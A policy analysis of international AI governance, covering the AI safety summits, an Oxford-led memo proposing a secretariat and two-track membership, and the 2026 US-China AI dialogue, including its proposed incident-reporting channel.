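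Civil-society groups got more access as the agenda grew. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts complained in an open letter that large technology companies would dominate a closed event. For the Paris summit, civil-society organisations could join working groups months in advance, which probably gave them more influence than just attending would have. But no rule required the host to explain what it did with their contributions.

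The most specific commitments came from the smaller summits. In Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish an account of how they would manage severe risks before the Paris summit. Some missed the deadline, and nobody was responsible for following up. The summits did not prompt all of the published frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had released theirs before Seoul. The promise probably made the most difference to companies that had not yet started.

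### What improvisation achieved

Velasco and 29 co-authors, led from Oxford, wrote their memo mostly before the Paris summit. They argue that the lack of formal structure had helped. A prime minister who chooses the subject and the guests stakes his own reputation on the event, so he is more likely to call other leaders and press companies for promises. Governments could also join without giving up any authority to a new organisation.

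The same freedom put continuity at risk. A new host could drop its predecessor's subject, its staff might not know what governments had promised the year before, and nobody could be sure who would host next. Later hosts might also lack officials who specialised in advanced AI, as Britain's did. Velasco and colleagues consulted people who had organised the earlier summits, so their judgement that those summits succeeded is not independent. Their description of the risks is more persuasive because the organisers had less reason to exaggerate them.

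They set out these options for a secretariat (a standing office that keeps records and prepares meetings) and for membership.

| Choice | Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | The host does the work, perhaps with the previous and next hosts | Cheap and quick to adapt | Knowledge gets lost |
| Secretariat | A small core team stays on, and each host adds its own staff | Some memory, with freedom for the host | Needs continuing money |
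| Secretariat | A permanent, independent office | Strongest record-keeping and follow-up | Slow to negotiate, and harder to change |
| Membership | The host decides | The guest list can fit the agenda | Looks arbitrary |
| Membership | Countries qualify by set criteria | Steady commitment from a few | Powerful members can dominate |
| Membership | A permanent core, plus the host's guests | Continuity and some variety | Friction between members and guests |
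| Membership | Every country may come | Broad legitimacy | Weak or slow agreements |

The recommended secretariat is a small core team. Most international bodies begin with a treaty that creates an office, which then organises the meetings. The AI summits would instead get an office only after governments had seen whether the meetings were worth having. An existing organisation could house the office, but the choice of host would matter politically. For example, China does not belong to the OECD and might distrust an office there.

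The memo also recommends choosing hosts two years ahead, holding technical meetings between the annual summits, and having three successive hosts agree on a shared plan. Hosts have already overlapped somewhat without such a rule. Britain helped run the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

### The two-track proposal

Membership is the memo's most contentious subject. Velasco and colleagues propose dividing each summit into two groups. A core group of governments would negotiate on advanced AI, including cross-border risks, with the leading AI companies as participants or observers. A broader group would discuss how AI could serve the public. They call these Track 1 and Track 2, but the terms differ from their usual diplomatic meaning because governments would take part in both.

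A core group could discuss, for instance, how to test models that might help someone build a weapon. Few countries can order these tests other than those where companies develop such models. A conference of 90 governments might spend its time drafting wording that all of them could accept. The broader group would give the other countries useful work, and the core group would keep its discussion short.

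Neither Paris nor New Delhi adopted this division, so their results give only indirect evidence about it. Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement supports the proposal. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, which a separate core group would have discussed. The American objection was different. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation, and a smaller group negotiating stricter rules would have been very unlikely to persuade him.

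The New Delhi declaration further complicates the argument, because the United States and China both endorsed it despite the broad agenda. Having many participants evidently doesn't stop major powers from signing, at least if the text commits them to little. A core group might produce a more demanding text, but fewer countries might sign it.

The charge that the proposal would reserve the hard questions for the powerful is largely correct. The memo's tentative core group consists of 15 countries and the EU. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America, and 13 of the countries that Britain invited to Bletchley are missing, including Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya, which was then a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The memo recommends neutral venues and rotating hosting between regions, but only core countries could host. Switzerland would therefore have been ineligible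 for the summit it is due to hold in 2027, as would every African country.

The memo's defenders could fairly reply that the list was only an illustration, that countries could qualify later, and that a separate core group is more honest than a large conference where a few governments settle everything in a side room. But the criteria are mostly about a country's AI industry, expertise and rules, and AI accidents can harm countries that have little of any of these. If an American company's AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would want a say in how quickly the company had to report it, but the proposal would put Kenya in the group discussing public benefits instead of the core group.

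The memo would give companies better access than most governments would have, by admitting leading laboratories to the core discussions. It calls civil society's perspectives essential but doesn't include civil society in those discussions. Two of its 30 named authors worked at Google DeepMind, though the memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

A less exclusive version could leave negotiation to the small group but require it to publish a draft two months before the summit and answer questions from the broader group. Countries that expect to suffer from an accident could then object before the summit. Velasco and colleagues want regular contact with the UN, whose Global Dialogue admits every country. The Dialogue would be an obvious place to collect the questions.

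Chinese experts disagree about this problem too. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who thinks AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. It also summarises an essay from a state-linked Chinese institute whose authors think only China and the United States have the resources to lead the way to an effective framework. On that view, even a core group of 15 countries would be too large a starting point.

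### Why Geneva disappointed

The official US-China dialogue began as such a group of two. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start it when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University, and the two delegations met in Geneva the following May.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the two delegations. The American one consisted of technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese one included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the head of the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Officials who usually negotiate on the technical side of AI governance did not lead the talks, though ministries responsible for science and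 industry took part.

Each government chose delegates who suited its aims. The United States wanted to manage the risks of a dangerous technology, while China saw the meeting more as part of steadying the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used climate talks. A Chinese diplomat could therefore consider a polite meeting a success, even though an American specialist in model testing might learn nothing useful from it.

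The agendas differed as well. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on advanced chips. Beijing wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance, which Washington did not endorse. Brookings reports that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, yet Geopolitechs does not name the defence ministry among the Chinese participants. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not agree on any projects.

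It was only a first meeting, and both governments described it as constructive. AI Safety China also credits the meeting with the leaders' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that November, but the evidence for this is no better than the evidence that the Track II talks led to the agreement.

The more serious failure of the Geneva talks was that no second round followed. Asia Society reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post that helped lead it survived the change of American president. The two governments then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this remarkable given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents.

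### What the governments wrote in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the agreement when Geopolitechs wrote about it, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned it in interviews.

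Bessent predicted that talks would begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* had reported that Bessent would lead the American side.

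After the state visit, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports in three sentences that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced much the same, but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

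Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). He had already called for human control in September (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). The Chinese-language readout adds that Trump favoured cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy. It doesn't mention the incident channel, military AI or whether officials had held the exchange promised for November.

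American officials described much more specific agreements the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent listed human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

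| 2026 | Chinese text | White House text | What American officials claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | No formal announcement when Beijing made its own | Talks would help keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals |
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, a round in November, an incident channel | The same, under the name "super intelligence" | Just before the summit, Trump said both countries opposed guardrails |
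| November | More communication on AI safety, and AI under human control | Nothing in writing on the claimed military agreement | Humans will take part in military decisions; there will be joint guardrails |

Bessent's claim is hard to assess because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. He also gave two versions of it, one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another in which they must be involved before a "major military operation". A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship would break the first rule but probably not the second. Xi may have agreed to one of these rules, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more precise than it was.

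Trump's two statements about guardrails are also hard to reconcile. In September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he rejected global AI regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). He could consistently accept guardrails agreed with China while rejecting UN rules, but the public can't judge whether he has done this until somebody describes the guardrails.

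### The incident channel's missing details

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers by mistake, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack and retaliate. A quick warning through the channel could prevent that. But neither government has published a definition of an incident or said who will answer a call and what information they must provide.

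Experts already disagree about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to another country's websites would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the port would meet Triolo's test as soon as somebody noticed it, but might not meet Chan's until the cranes stopped. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered about a stolen model or a market crash.

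As with a domestic reporting rule, a narrow definition would bring warnings too late, while a broad one would produce more reports than staff could handle. The two countries could start with a short list of incidents, such as unauthorised access to hospitals, power grids, ports, and military or nuclear systems, and review it after six months.

Bessent wants a channel for the US and China to promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions. They would also need authority to contact a minister at any hour. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly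 reach both leaders.

Journalists have compared the channel with the Cold War hotline, but the 1963 hotline agreement was much more detailed. It specified the equipment, the cable route and the languages for messages between Washington and Moscow. Even a working line can go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The American and Chinese armed forces agreed in September 2026 to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials will therefore have to decide which channel to use when an AI incident involves a weapon.

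A government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about, and Australia learnt of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI chose to report it. Triolo says the US and China would therefore both need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the American official could first learn about the port from her Chinese counterpart.

The content of a message matters because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim that it was an accident. Suppose, in an invented example, that Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate. Washington would certainly send a reassuring message after an accident, but would also send one three times in four after an attack. The message should therefore lower Beijing's estimate only to 33 percent. Now suppose the message has to include the agent's logs, and that an attacker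 could produce convincing fakes only one time in ten. The chance of an attack then falls to about 6 percent.

Detailed logs would make a warning much more credible, but they could also reveal to a rival how the model works. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One solution would be to agree beforehand on the minimum a warning should include, such as the time, the systems affected, the agent's instructions and proof that someone had shut the agent down. Technical staff could test whether that was enough by exchanging logs of staged incidents.

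### What the forums gained and lost

The summits have grown without becoming much more formal. They still lack the mandate, membership rules and duty to respond that formalisation can involve. The US-China dialogue has official status and the two presidents' support, but its rules are just as limited.

| | AI summits | Official US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ministers can sign for their countries, though some refuse | Officials speak for their governments |
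| Continuity | The Safety Report and some overlap between hosts | Depends on the two leaders' meetings |
| Follow-up | Companies face a new audience each year, but no office checks | A promised next round, with no published progress report |
| Deniability | Low for signed texts | Lower than in unofficial talks, but high for unwritten claims |
| Flexibility | High for the host | Limited by disputes over trade and chips |
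| Room for outsiders | Grew with the guest list | None announced |

Although the dialogue is official, either side can still deny what it agreed to. Bessent described the military agreement on television and neither side wrote it down, so Beijing would never have to admit breaking it. An unwritten agreement may have been the most the two leaders could manage, and it could still make a general more cautious, but it gives the officers who design weapons no written rules to follow.

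Combining AI with trade has also had mixed effects. Bessent can get a subject onto the president's agenda, while an envoy for emerging technology might struggle to, but a dispute over chips can now damage the safety talks. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved there, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The governments could protect the incident channel by agreeing to keep it open during any trade dispute.

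Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole China-U.S. relationship (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The plan could give the channel a written mandate and permanent staff. The channel would then depend less on the two leaders' good personal relationship and be more likely to survive a change of president than the Geneva dialogue was.

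### Are unofficial talks still useful?

A sceptic could say that Track II talks have now served their purpose. Officials can question each other directly, and professors who don't represent their government may confuse the other side about what that government wants. A ministry might also send awkward questions to an unofficial group to avoid answering them.

But the official US-China dialogue on AI has already lapsed once. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting during that time, so at least some people in each country knew whom to call and what the other side meant by its terms. This is the best argument for continuing the teams' meetings, even though their earlier work did not prevent confusion at the Geneva talks.

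Unofficial groups can also work on details that officials find risky to discuss. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's side, told Chinese readers before the May summit that a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic. According to AI Safety China, her narrower suggestions include technical exchanges on evaluating AI, exercises based on imagined accidents, and ways to communicate about incidents. Such exercises are easier for private experts because they can admit that a plan failed without embarrassing a government. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly told VOA that discussing how each country sees the risks was the most realistic short-term goal.

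To help the official dialogue, such a group needs a specific question and someone who intends to use the answer. Officials could give the American and Chinese experts short descriptions of 30 real and invented incidents and ask each team separately which ones warrant a call, how soon and with what evidence. The cases on which the teams agreed could go into a draft definition, and officials would know which disagreements to negotiate themselves.
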